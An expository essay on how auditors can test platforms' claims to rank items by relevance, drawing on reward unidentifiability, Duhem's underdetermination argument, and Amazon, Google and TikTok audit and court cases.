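# Testing whether a platform ranks by relevance when the auditor's measure of relevance is disputed

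## What a test of the relevance claim has to assume

Search engines, online shops, booking sites and video services hold more items than anyone will look through, so they have to order them. The companies that run them often say that the order follows relevance to the user. The relevance claim is the statement that a platform orders items so as to maximize their relevance, quality or usefulness to the user. The order affects how much money these companies make, because users tend to choose items near the top. Many platforms have favoured items that they gain more from displaying, such as their own products or products that earn them a higher commission. Self-preferencing is ranking one's own products or services above comparable ones from others.

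SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960, came to offer flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how American's staff learned that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best answer to their query. The staff then looked for sorting criteria that matched American's own flights, such as connecting points and nonstop service, and called this "screen science". Travellers do like nonstop flights, so a defender of the list could truthfully have said that it sorted on things passengers care about. The bias eventually grew crude enough for travel agents and competitors to notice, and American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the company had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation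 systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Auditors seldom get a confession like Crandall's. An algorithm audit examines an automated system for harmful or improper behaviour, usually without access to its code. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) lists the main ways to get data without the platform's help: scripts that copy what the site displays (scraping), fake accounts that imitate users with chosen traits (sock puppets), recruited users who pass on what they see, and surveys.

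The idea of auditing a platform comes from the audit studies that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version for the job market, researchers write two equivalent applications, put the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and count the replies. The researchers know that the applicants are equally qualified because they invented them. Someone who audits a shop's ranking usually can't invent the products, which differ in quality, so she needs a measure of how good each one was before she can say that the shop favoured one of them.

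Suppose a shop sells five electric kettles, one under its own brand, and says it lists them by relevance. An auditor copies the list and each kettle's average star rating.

| Place in the shop's list | Kettle | Stars | Days to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House (the shop's own) | 4.1 | 1 |
| 2 | Alder | 4.6 | 3 |
| 3 | Birch | 4.4 | 2 |
| 4 | Cedar | 4.3 | 3 |
| 5 | Damson | 3.9 | 2 |

The house kettle should rank fourth by star rating, so the auditor reports that the shop's claim to rank by relevance is false. The shop answers that star ratings leave out delivery speed, and that the house kettle arrives the next day.

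### Relevance, quality and satisfaction

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Relevance, in the narrow sense, is how well an item fits a query, including the need behind the words typed. Quality is how good the item is, regardless of who is searching. Satisfaction is how the user judges the result. An excellent stove-top kettle has high quality but little relevance to someone who wants an electric one, and a shopper whose kettle broke this morning may be most satisfied with a mediocre one that arrives tomorrow.

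Satisfaction can also differ from relevance. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders, known as "reply girls", posted videos with revealing thumbnails and marked them as responses to popular topical clips, so that the site would recommend them to people who had just watched the news. Some people complained loudly, but Sandvig and colleagues point out that a viewer who clicked may well have been satisfied, whether or not the video was related to the topic.

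Star ratings show how past buyers judged a kettle. To use them to challenge the shop's relevance claim, the auditor has to assume that they track the kettle's quality, and that quality determines how well it suits a new shopper who typed "kettle". A concrete procedure that stands for an abstract quantity is called an operationalization. Hers is also an outside measure, meaning that she built it without the platform's data. The shop will have an internal measure, the score or metric it uses to judge relevance, which may well include delivery times, returns and clicks.

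### Every order maximizes some score

An objective is a rule that gives every possible ordering a number. A ranking maximizes the objective if no other ordering gets a higher number. In a common construction each item has a score *s*, each place on the page has a weight *w* (higher places get more attention, so they weigh more), and the number for the whole list is

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅,

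where s₁ is the score of whatever stands first, and so on down.

Suppose a random shuffle puts the five kettles in the order Damson, Cedar, House, Alder, Birch. If Damson is given a score of 5, Cedar 4, House 3, Alder 2 and Birch 1, and the weights of the five places also run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the shuffled list gets T = 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55. None of the other 119 orderings gets as much, because each has at least one pair of neighbours with the lower-scored kettle on top. Swapping that pair raises T by the difference between the two weights times the difference between the two scores, both of which are positive, so only the shuffled ordering can be the maximum. Scores and weights assigned this way give the same result for any number of items in any order.

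Numbering the items in any list by position, with the highest number first, produces a score that matches the list's order. A platform that says only "our list runs by our relevance score" has therefore made a claim that any ordering would satisfy. Similarly, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other.

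Machine learning researchers met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is pursuing. A reward function gives the number the agent receives for each state of the world it reaches. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, with observing that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour in a fixed environment.

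Ng and Russell's theorem, as Amin and Singh restate it, gives the exact condition. Let R be the list of rewards, π the observed behaviour, P_π the matrix of probabilities of moving from state to state under that behaviour, P_a the same matrix for an agent that takes action *a*, I the identity matrix and γ the discount on future reward. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

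The left side is what the agent would lose, starting from each state, by taking *a* once and then returning to its usual policy (its rule for choosing actions). If every reward is zero, the left side is zero whatever the agent did, so all behaviour is optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function trivial when every policy earns the same under it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that the zero reward fits any behaviour only if the agent may leave some equally good actions unused. Shops meet this condition because they don't have to shuffle tied items at random. If they did, a fixed order would show that the shop did not regard the items as tied.

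The trivial case has a commercial counterpart. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that someone looking up a medical symptom might be equally satisfied by WebMD, the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Google's own health service. If so, every ordering of the four is equally satisfying, and a search engine that always puts its own service first still maximizes satisfaction and so meets the relevance claim.

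More observation helps only if the reward stays the same while the circumstances change. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment removes (the zero reward, and changes of unit such as doubling every reward) from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has watched too little. Watching the same agent in further environments reduces the second kind, and if the observer can design those environments freely, a small, logarithmic number of them is enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar result in a somewhat different model. There, a single policy, even perfectly known, doesn't determine the rewards, but optimal policies under two discount rates, or under sufficiently different laws of motion, determine them up to a constant. Both results assume a fixed reward, so if the shop may use a different score for every query and every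 day, a thousand pages of search results narrow nothing down. Even an auditor who recovered the score perfectly could not tell from the numbers alone whether they measured relevance or profit margin.

The relevance claim can be tested only if someone restricts in advance what counts as relevance. Suppose the shop commits to defining relevance as stars minus a fixed penalty *c* for each day of waiting. The house kettle ranks above Alder only if 4.1 − *c* > 4.6 − 3*c*, which requires *c* > 0.25. Alder ranks above Birch only if 4.6 − 3*c* > 4.4 − 2*c*, which requires *c* < 0.2. No value of *c* meets both conditions, so under this definition delivery speed can explain why the house kettle leads but not the order of the rest of the list.

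The shop can fall back on a different formula, in which only next-day delivery earns a bonus, worth more than half a star. This formula fits the whole list. It also newly commits the shop to the claim that Alder must move to the top if its maker starts to deliver the next day.

### What a failed test refutes

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, described the general predicament. In the kettle case it looks like this.

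- H, the claim under test: the shop orders kettles by relevance.
- A, an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further assumption without which the claim predicts nothing observable: star ratings measure relevance.
- O, the observation: the kettles appear in order of their stars.

H by itself implies nothing about stars. H and A together imply O. The auditor looks, and O is false. What follows is that "H and A" is false, and no more than that:

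(H ∧ A) → O, ¬O, therefore ¬(H ∧ A), which is the same as ¬H ∨ ¬A.

Either the shop does not rank by relevance, or stars do not measure relevance, or both. Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). His example was Foucault's experiment on light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the reverse. Duhem denied that this refuted the theory, because the prediction came from a whole system of optics and the mistake could lie anywhere in it.

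A combines several assumptions. The auditor also assumes that the ratings are genuine and that the page she copied is the page shoppers see. Harpenau and colleagues warn about assumptions like the second, because data that a platform supplies through a programming interface may not match what it displays, and sock puppets imitate real users imperfectly. The shop could blame any of these assumptions for an unfavorable result.

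Passing the test would not have settled the matter either. If the house kettle had earned the most stars and appeared first, the page might still have come from a shop that sorts by profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes holist underdetermination, where a prediction fails and one cannot tell which assumption to drop, from contrastive underdetermination, where the same evidence supports rival theories. The shuffled kettles are a contrastive case because their order fits any number of scores.

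This doesn't make the shop's reply an evasion. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's mechanics, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein later explained the anomaly. The reasoning was the same in both cases, and it took observation to find out whether each planet existed. Delivery speed may or may not explain the shop's ranking, and a good time to check would be the day Alder's maker starts next-day delivery.

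Philosophers often run Duhem's argument together with a stronger one from Quine (1951), who wrote in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "any statement can be held true come what may", as long as we are willing to give up enough of our other beliefs. We might have to put an awkward observation down to hallucination, or even revise the laws of logic. Gillies, a philosopher of science, treats the two as separate theses. They also differ in scope. Quine meant all knowledge, while Duhem was writing about physics, and a section heading in his *Physical Theory and Experiment* expressly contrasts it with physiology, where he thought testing was logically simpler. Later philosophers have mostly accepted Quine's wider scope, which is why the argument applies to everyday objects such as kettles, but they have been warier of his stronger claim. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*,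 argues that Duhem never held that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else, though Adolf Grünbaum and others had read him that way.

Duhem's point is enough for the shop to argue that stars may be the wrong measure. To argue that no measure could ever count against it, the shop would need Quine's, and even that is not quite enough. Quine thought that we choose among possible revisions on grounds of simplicity and conservatism, changing as little as we can, and he nowhere suggested that every way of rescuing a hypothesis is equally reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan complained that radical conclusions about the limits of evidence depend on sliding from the weak thesis that a rescue is possible to the strong thesis that evidence cannot decide. How to divide the blame between H and A in a given case depends on how probable each was before the test.

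The parties disagree about what an auditor can do about A. Platforms tend to say that outsiders measure the wrong thing and that only the company has the data to see what users want. A more radical view is that relevance is a matter of opinion, so no measure of it can be right or wrong. Others reject both views and hold that judges, surveys and experiments can measure relevance from outside well enough to test the claim. Some would do without the measure and look for patterns that no ranking by relevance should produce, whatever relevance turns out to be.

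## The platforms' case that outsiders measure the wrong thing

Amazon told a committee of the US Congress that it designs its shop to "feature the items customers will want to purchase", whoever sells them (*Responses to Questions for the Record following the July 16, 2019, Hearing*, 2019). To predict which items those are, Amazon said, it considers how often people buy a product, whether the title and description match the query, what the product costs and whether it is in stock. It denied taking any account of whether it owns the brand when it ranks products.

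An auditor can copy titles and prices from the page, but she can't see how many people bought a particular kettle after typing "kettle", or how many of them returned it. *Amazon Faces Questions Over How It Lists Prices* (Rao, 2016) reported that Amazon had described its ranking as drawing on this kind of data from millions of customers. Outsiders sometimes make the same argument on a platform's behalf. *Is Google really getting worse?*, from the trade publication Search Engine Land, quotes Michael King, who is inclined to trust Google's search changes because Google has "a top-level view of performance that someone from the outside can never have".

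Relevance also depends on who is searching. A shopper replacing a broken kettle and one choosing a wedding present need different lists, so an auditor who gives each kettle a single score will disagree with at least one list, even if each is right for its shopper.

Some disagreement would be normal even if everyone wanted the same thing. Suppose star ratings capture half of the variation in what shoppers care about, and the other half (delivery, durability, ease of return) has nothing to do with stars. The correlation between stars and relevance is then √0.5, or about 0.71. If both halves follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that a perfectly faithful ranking puts in the "wrong" order by stars is

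arccos(0.71) / π = 45° / 180° = 25%.

On a correctly ranked page of 60 products, an auditor could still find a lower-rated product above a higher-rated one in about 440 of the 1,770 pairs. If stars capture only a quarter of the variation, the share of such pairs rises to a third.

This explains why a faithful ranking would disagree with star ratings, but not why the disagreements would favour the platform's own products. Those products would have to be better in ways that star ratings don't measure. Platforms therefore tend to argue more specifically that the auditor left out a factor, measured a different concept, relied on an unusual sample or tested a system that has since changed.

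### Leaving out a factor

Several merchants often sell the same product on Amazon. The company shows their offers on one page and picks one as the default, which shoppers buy by clicking a button in the "Buy Box". This choice is easier to audit than the kettle case because the product is the same and only the offers differ. Amazon told Congress that it features the offer it predicts customers would choose if they compared all the offers in detail.

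ProPublica's September 2016 investigation, *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn’t*, looked at 250 frequently purchased products. About three-quarters of the time, the Buy Box went to Amazon or to a merchant who paid for "Fulfilled by Amazon", the company's storage and shipping service, even when others offered the product for much less. For a tube of super glue, it went to Amazon's own offer of $7.80, plus $6.51 for shipping added at checkout, although another merchant with a 95% satisfaction rating charged $6.75 with free shipping. Buying all 250 products from the Buy Box would have cost nearly 20% more than always choosing the cheapest offer.

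Amazon's spokesman, Erik Fairleigh, replied that great prices were "not all" and that "fast, free delivery" was among the things that were "critically important". This is a proper missing-factor rebuttal because it names something an auditor could measure. ProPublica had compared offers by price and shipping cost, not by speed. ProPublica itself suggested this defence, writing that Amazon might think its delivery gave customers the best possible satisfaction at a higher price. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Amazon also said that the investigation relied on assumptions, but that objection alone gives an auditor nothing to check.

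Raval (2022), in *Steering in One Click*, later examined the Buy Box using a much larger dataset of about 3.5 million offers for 833,667 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. His statistical model predicts which offer wins based on its price, its seller's ratings, whether it is in stock, and whether Amazon sells or ships it. For products with more than one offer, the model predicted the winner correctly 80% of the time. Raval then compared Amazon's retail arm with a hypothetical merchant that has a million customer ratings and a score of 100%.

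Even a perfect merchant was at a disadvantage to Amazon. The penalty was equivalent to raising his price by 16% if he shipped through Amazon and by 46% if he shipped the goods himself. In the model, a kettle he offered at $25 would be equivalent to one Amazon offered at $29 in the first case and $36.50 in the second.

Raval's model doesn't include shipping time, so slower delivery may account for some of the 46%, as Amazon would say. Slower delivery is a poor explanation for the 16%, because merchants who ship through Amazon get the same Prime status as Amazon's own offers, with free two-day shipping for paying Prime members. In one such case from March 2021, Raval shows Amazon selling a video game from the Buy Box for $25.10 while a merchant using Amazon's shipping offered it for $24.99 with the same guaranteed delivery date.

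Fast delivery might still explain most of the Buy Boxes that Amazon's retail arm wins through preferential treatment. Raval estimated that if Amazon treated its retail arm like a perfect merchant who ships through Amazon, the retail arm would lose only half a percentage point of Buy Boxes. If Amazon also dropped the preference for its own shipping, the retail arm would lose 7.2 points. Most of that loss comes from the shipping preference, which fast delivery could justify, but without delivery times in the model, an auditor can't tell how much of the preference is justified.

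Search results are harder to audit than the Buy Box because they rank different products. For *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), The Markup ran 11,342 popular searches on one day in January 2021 and kept the 3,492 whose first page included at least one product from Amazon's own brands or from brands sold only on Amazon. Those brands made up 5.8% of the products on the pages and took first place in 19.5% of the searches, while competing brands made up 76.9% and took first place in 20.8%. Advertisers had bought the remaining first places.

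The reporters also trained a model to predict which of the top two unsponsored products on a page came first, using 1,415 such pairs and seven pieces of information about each.

| What the model knew | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All seven pieces of information | 73.2% |
| All except whether the product was an Amazon brand or exclusive | 63.5% |
| All except the number of reviews | 69.9% |
| All except star ratings | 71.9% |
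| All except a random number, added as a control | 72.3% |
| Only whether the product was an Amazon brand or exclusive | 70.7% |

Removing the star ratings worsened the model's performance barely more than removing a random number did. This looks bad for Amazon if stars measure relevance, but Amazon could reply that stars evidently have little to do with its idea of relevance, so ranking a lower-rated product first isn't a departure from it. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021) gives the example of an Amazon cinnamon cereal with four stars that appeared above Cap'n Crunch and Honey Nut Cheerios, which had five. Each cereal's stars come from people who chose to buy it, and a shopper who wants cinnamon cereal may not care how highly other people rated a honey one.

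The Markup acknowledged that Amazon probably uses return rates, click-through rates (how often people who see a product click on it) and sales, none of which The Markup could see in full. It also left out price because pack sizes varied. But the model's seven inputs included whether the product was among the three most clicked for a popular search and whether Amazon shipped it, so the model partly accounted for the 2016 argument about delivery. The Markup published its code and data so that others could redo the analysis.

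Amazon had already named factors that might fill the gap. It told Congress in 2019 that its own brands had on average better reviews, "lower return rates, and higher repeat purchase rates" than comparable brands. It was explaining why it promotes those brands, not how search ranks them. Anyone can check the reviews, but only Amazon can check returns and repeat purchases. In 65.3% of the cases where Amazon put one of its brands or exclusives first, that product had a lower star rating than competing products further down. Better reviews can't be why those products came first, though Amazon's claim about averages could still be true.

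After The Markup's report, a spokeswoman said that Amazon had "sought to correct the record" on inaccurate articles, but The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Lawmakers Demand Answers from Amazon* (2021) states that the newsroom had received no correction request. The House Judiciary Committee (2022) recounts that Amazon then blamed "key misunderstandings and speculation". Its lawyers said that an internal investigation had cleared it and that its algorithms did not list Amazon products first. The Committee asked for the business records that would prove this, and Amazon refused to provide them. By this account, Amazon withheld data that could have tested its own explanation, but the account is one-sided, since the Committee was by then accusing Amazon of obstruction.

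### Measuring a different concept

In Amazon's direct answer to The Markup, which did not mention returns, spokeswoman Nell Rona said that listings labeled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements" and not search results. On this view, The Markup's criticism didn't apply to the ranking, because it had counted listings that the ranking didn't place.

The published figures allow a rough check of how much this would explain. Amazon brands and exclusives took first place in 19.5% of searches, and 83.9% of those first-place products had the label. Excluding the labeled products lowers the figure to about 3.1%. Advertisers took 59.7% of first places and merchandising placements another 16.4%, leaving 23.9% that both sides would call search results. Amazon's brands and exclusives took 3.1 out of that 23.9, or about 13%. They made up about 7% of the unpaid products, so their share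 of first places was about twice their share of products. The Markup's method also counts the labeled products as unpaid results, which gives Amazon's brands and exclusives 48% of unpaid first places, seven times their share of products.

So accepting the rebuttal would make a large difference, but there are two reasons not to accept it entirely. First, the labelled products appeared in the grid that Amazon calls search results in its own source code, and a shopper would have to know Amazon's internal vocabulary to tell them apart from the rest. Second, Rona said that Amazon shows these placements according to signals that include "relevance to the customer's shopping query", so Amazon was making the relevance claim about them too, even though it calls them merchandising.

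The Markup commissioned a survey that asked 1,000 American adults what they expected of the first unpaid result on Amazon.

| Expected first result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The best seller | 21% |
| The best rated | 17% |
| The lowest price | 11% |
| One of Amazon's own brands | 17% |
| Not sure | 33% |

The Markup emphasized that half of the respondents expected one of the first three. But only about one shopper in six expected the order to follow the ratings, which also shows how hard it is to choose an outside measure. An auditor who relied on ratings alone would hold Amazon to a standard that most of its customers don't expect.

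A dispute over YouTube is more directly about which concept to measure. In 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied which videos volunteers regretted watching, whereas YouTube relies on surveys that ask viewers whether they were satisfied. Both can be right about the same recommendations: if a viewer watches 100 recommended videos, is satisfied with 95 and regrets five, YouTube can truthfully report 95% satisfaction and Mozilla can truthfully collect five regrets. She can even be satisfied with a video at midnight and regret it the next morning because she wishes she had gone to bed.

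An objection of this sort can be checked by asking the same people about the same videos twice, once just after watching and once later, to see how often satisfied viewers come to regret what they watched. Collecting more data of either kind would not be enough. Regret is mostly a sign of bad recommendations if satisfied viewers rarely come to feel it, but if they often do, YouTube's surveys are missing something that viewers care about.

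### Relying on an unusual sample

ProPublica also audited the page where Amazon lists all the offers for a product. Amazon stated on its website that it sorted this list by "ascending Price + Shipping", so the right measure was not in dispute. ProPublica found that the list left out shipping costs only for Amazon and for merchants who paid for its shipping service, which moved their offers up in more than 80% of cases. Amazon's super glue ranked fifth and would have ranked 39th with shipping included.

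Amazon responded by attacking the sample. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Shopping Algorithm* explains that the reporters' software collected 6,973 merchant listings by imitating a Brooklyn shopper without Prime and adding products to the cart to find the shipping cost. Prime members don't pay that cost, and neither did people whose eligible orders came to $49 or more. A few hours after publication, Amazon said that "9 out of 10" items ordered could ship for free, and that it had designed its sorting for those items.

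ProPublica's *Amazon Defends Its Pricing Algorithm But Leaves Out Billions in Sales* answered that the original story had already said the list was correct for those shoppers, and that a tenth of sales at a company with more than $100 billion in revenue still came to billions of dollars. A tenth may be too low, because Amazon said only that nine out of ten items ordered *can* ship for free. The super glue can too, if the buyer joins Prime or adds enough to the cart. Amazon didn't say how many buyers paid nothing for shipping. Its figure also left out anyone who saw $6.51 added at checkout and didn't order.

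The objection only partly explains the glue result. Amazon's offer cost the shopper in Brooklyn $7.56 more than the cheaper one, while it cost a Prime member $1.05 more. ProPublica's choice of shopper therefore produced most of the gap, but Amazon's offer was more expensive for both. Amazon would have to cite delivery speed to defend putting that offer in the Buy Box. It can't use the same defense for the list, which is ordered by price and shipping.

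Philipp Götza, a search consultant writing in Search Engine Land and not speaking for Google, made a similar objection to *Is Google Getting Worse?*, a 2024 study by Bevendorff and colleagues. According to his article, the study followed about 7,400 searches of the form "best" plus a type of product, in 2022 and 2023. It assessed the results by their vocabulary richness, readability, structure, signs of search engine optimization, and links that earn the page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. Götza objected that product reviews had been full of commission-seeking spam for decades and were only one of many fields that Google covers. He also thought the quality measures were "a fraction" of what Google takes into account.

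Götza is right that a study of product reviews can't show that Google got worse at answering questions about medicine or train times. But the study is still informative about product reviews, which matter because many people searching for them are about to spend money. Its findings were also milder than its reputation suggests. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" in the amount of spam since the experiment began, and that Google did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo. Anyone who suspects that the choice of searches drove the result could repeat the measurements on a broader set. Götza reports no such attempt, and complains that this area of research lacks replications.

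He applies a less convincing standard to surveys of Google's users. He mentions three, with fewer than 1,000, about 2,000 and about 9,000 respondents, and calls them too small to generalize from. But a random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points whether the population is a city or a continent, so size isn't the surveys' weakness. The stronger objections are that all the respondents lived in the United States and that one survey asked them to agree or disagree that search engines were "becoming less useful", which, as Götza points out, encourages them to agree.

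Search Engine Land also quotes Rand Fishkin, who prefers to judge Google by the number of searches each person makes, which is as high as ever. This measure uses data on everyone instead of an unrepresentative sample, but it may not measure quality. The same article reports that Google deliberately made its results worse for three months in 2020 and lost very little revenue. If people keep searching when the results get worse, the number of searches doesn't show that the results are good.

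An audit that relies on a small group of volunteers may also reveal more about their tastes than about the platform, because each volunteer's feed reflects what she has liked and followed before. This objection could be raised against a 2020 audit in which AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, used volunteers to examine whether Instagram favoured pictures that showed bare skin. An auditor can partly answer it by giving all the volunteers the same accounts to follow and comparing what those accounts posted with what appeared in the feeds. She would still need many volunteers with different histories to rule out their earlier behaviour as the cause of any pattern.

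### Testing a system that has changed

A platform can accept an audit's methods and findings and still object that its system has since changed. Amazon's Buy Box seems to be an example. The Markup's *When Amazon Takes the Buy Box, It Doesn’t Give It Up* (2021) reports that researchers at Northeastern University saw the winning merchant change for seven in ten products over six weeks in 2016. Five years later, The Markup compared two snapshots taken 12 weeks apart and found a change for fewer than three in ten.

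Part of that difference may come from how often the two teams checked. The Northeastern researchers tracked their products throughout the six weeks, while The Markup looked twice. According to an industry guide that Raval cites, Amazon rotates the Buy Box among merchants, so two equally good ones might each hold it half the time. Two snapshots of such a pair would show a change half the time, while daily checks for six weeks would almost certainly find one. The Buy Box could therefore look much more stable in 2021 than in 2016 even if Amazon's system had not changed. The Markup's sample also differed from Northeastern's, which consisted of best-selling products.

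Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of audit results in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They tried to repeat two earlier audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and borrowed some measures from a third. Those audits examined what makes TikTok adapt its main feed to a user. They didn't test a relevance claim, but they used sock puppets, which many tests of ranking depend on.

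The team ran its fake accounts in pairs in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the Boeker and Urman study. One account in each pair only watched videos. The other also liked some, followed their creators, watched certain videos for longer or appeared to be in another country. Each account went through 250 videos per session, and most completed four sessions about a day apart. The researchers then compared the videos' popularity and hashtags.

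| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Effect of watching time | Little gain beyond 75% of a video's length | Little effect below 100%, strong effect at 400% |
| Similarity between the feeds of accounts that behaved identically | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

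The last result held up, but the others changed. Mosnar and colleagues found several possible reasons. TikTok had added livestreams, about one in 20 items, and many more adverts, about one in four. Boeker and Urman had set some of their accounts to look for a sports event that was long over by 2025, so the new team had to choose other interests. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to drop the country.

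Other reasons had nothing to do with TikTok. The code for one of the earlier audits was incomplete, and the link to the other's code was broken. In some tests, the original instructions also had the fake users watch the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the rest, which would give the recommender the opposite signal from the one the researchers intended. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months.

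The choice of measure also mattered. To compare two videos, the team divided the number of hashtags they shared by the total number of distinct hashtags on both. By this measure, accounts in other countries mostly had feeds very unlike those of American accounts. The team then compared the same feeds using a more lenient measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share a single hashtag, or if a hashtag on one contains a hashtag on the other (as "cutecat" contains "cat"). American accounts' feeds were now 80–90% similar to each other and around 65% similar to those of most foreign accounts, so location appeared to matter much less.

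Mosnar and colleagues also checked whether TikTok had recorded what their fake accounts did, by requesting the accounts' data under European data protection law. TikTok's records of the videos watched were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Genuine users' likes and follows were also missing if made on TikTok's website, but not if made in the mobile app. This could explain why following a creator seemed to matter less in 2025, since the recommender may never have received data on the accounts' follows.

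None of this makes the earlier findings false for their own time. The team repeated some of its tests with fresh accounts within the same two months and found no significant differences, so the feed was stable enough to measure over a short period. But instability casts doubt on claims about the present that rely on an old audit, and on claims that the platform has improved because a second audit gave a milder result. Mosnar and colleagues recommend that auditors run their audits continuously and publish their code and the videos they encountered, so that a later team can separate a change in the algorithm from a change in what people post. TikTok could help, since it knows when it altered its recommender.

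## The view that relevance is an opinion with no fact to test

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2011 that "there's no 'correct' set of search results". This argument is more radical than Amazon's, which was that ProPublica and The Markup had measured the wrong thing, implying that there was a right thing to measure. Schmidt's claim implies that no set of results can be wrong, so an auditor would have nothing to measure.

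In *Speech Engines*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2014) lists several lawsuits in which Google made this argument. It has succeeded most in American courts, where the First Amendment limits lawsuits over what people say and often requires the claimant to prove a statement false. Under European law, a case can instead depend on whether a platform treated its rivals equally, regardless of its opinion of them.

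### Search King v. Google

Search King ran an advertising network that placed its clients' adverts and links on websites that ranked highly on Google. It set its prices using PageRank, Google's score of up to 10 for web pages. Google computed the score from the links between pages, on the theory that people find heavily linked pages more relevant. A link from a highly ranked site also raised the ranking of the site it pointed to.

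Google cut Search King's own PageRank from 8 to 4, and Search King's traffic fell sharply. Search King sued in 2002 for tortious interference (wrongfully damaging someone's business dealings with others). It argued that PageRanks were "objectively verifiable" and that Google had maliciously changed its score after learning that Search King was a competitor. Google said selling links undermined the integrity of PageRank. According to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*, Search King had its old score back by November 2002 but continued the suit "as a matter of principle".

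A federal court in Oklahoma refused an injunction in January 2003 and dismissed the case in May. It held that a PageRank was an opinion about a site's significance, and that the First Amendment protected this opinion because there was "no conceivable way to prove" it false. It reasoned in part that every search engine uses a different algorithm and gets a different result. Grimmelmann replies that people could also use different methods to estimate how many jellybeans would fill a stadium, but some of their answers would still be wrong.

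According to *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc.*, Samson's summary of the January ruling, Google had admitted that it lowered the score on purpose and that its normal algorithm would have given a higher one. So the score of 4 would have been false as a statement of what Google's usual formula produced. The court instead read it as Google's opinion of what the site deserved, and that opinion may have been sincere, because Google objected to the sale of links.

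CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) called it interesting that the court treated a computer's output as an opinion. KinderStart, a website with information about children, raised a similar point when it sued Google over its ranking in 2006, alleging that PageRank "is not a mere statement of opinion", according to the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (2007) that ended the case. KinderStart could quote Google's website, which said that there was "no human involvement or manipulation of results" and called Google a source of "objective information". Google answered in court that "no amount of discovery" (the exchange of evidence before trial) could change the fact that PageRank was its opinion.

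The two descriptions can be reconciled. A school that ranks its pupils by a formula makes a judgment when it decides how much each subject counts, and then does arithmetic. People can disagree about the weights, but anyone with the marks can check the school's arithmetic.

### Rankings as editorial judgment

The fullest defence of the opinion view is Volokh and Falk (2012), *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, which Google commissioned. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, was then affiliated with the law firm Mayer Brown, where Donald Falk was a partner. In a blog post of the same title, Volokh said he had written the paper "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic".

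Volokh and Falk compare a search engine to a newspaper, whose editors decide which stories to run and which to put on the front page. The Supreme Court has ruled that the government can't force a newspaper to print what it would rather leave out, and it has extended this freedom to the organizers of a parade made up of other people's floats. Volokh and Falk argue that search engines have the same freedom when they arrange links to other people's pages. In their view, using an algorithm makes no difference, because its engineers build in their judgments about what users will find useful.

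Critics said that Google misled users who expected neutral results. Volokh and Falk answer that Google never guaranteed neutrality, and that even an express claim to objectivity doesn't turn an opinion into a fact. They cite a failed lawsuit against Gartner, an information technology adviser that had advertised the "ultimate objectivity" of its analysis. They also cite the novelist William Blatty's lawsuit against the *New York Times* for leaving his book off its bestseller list. But the number of copies a book has sold is a matter of fact, and Blatty lost, as Grimmelmann explains, because the list did not refer to him or his novel.

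Another of their cases shows more clearly that a statement can be both protected and false. Readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill after relying on it to choose wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, but whether a mushroom is poisonous is still a question of fact. By contrast, the publisher of an aeronautical chart had to pay after a pilot crashed while relying on the chart, which showed an instrument landing system at an airport that didn't have one. Both publications misinformed people about matters of fact, and the courts disagreed only about who should bear the cost.

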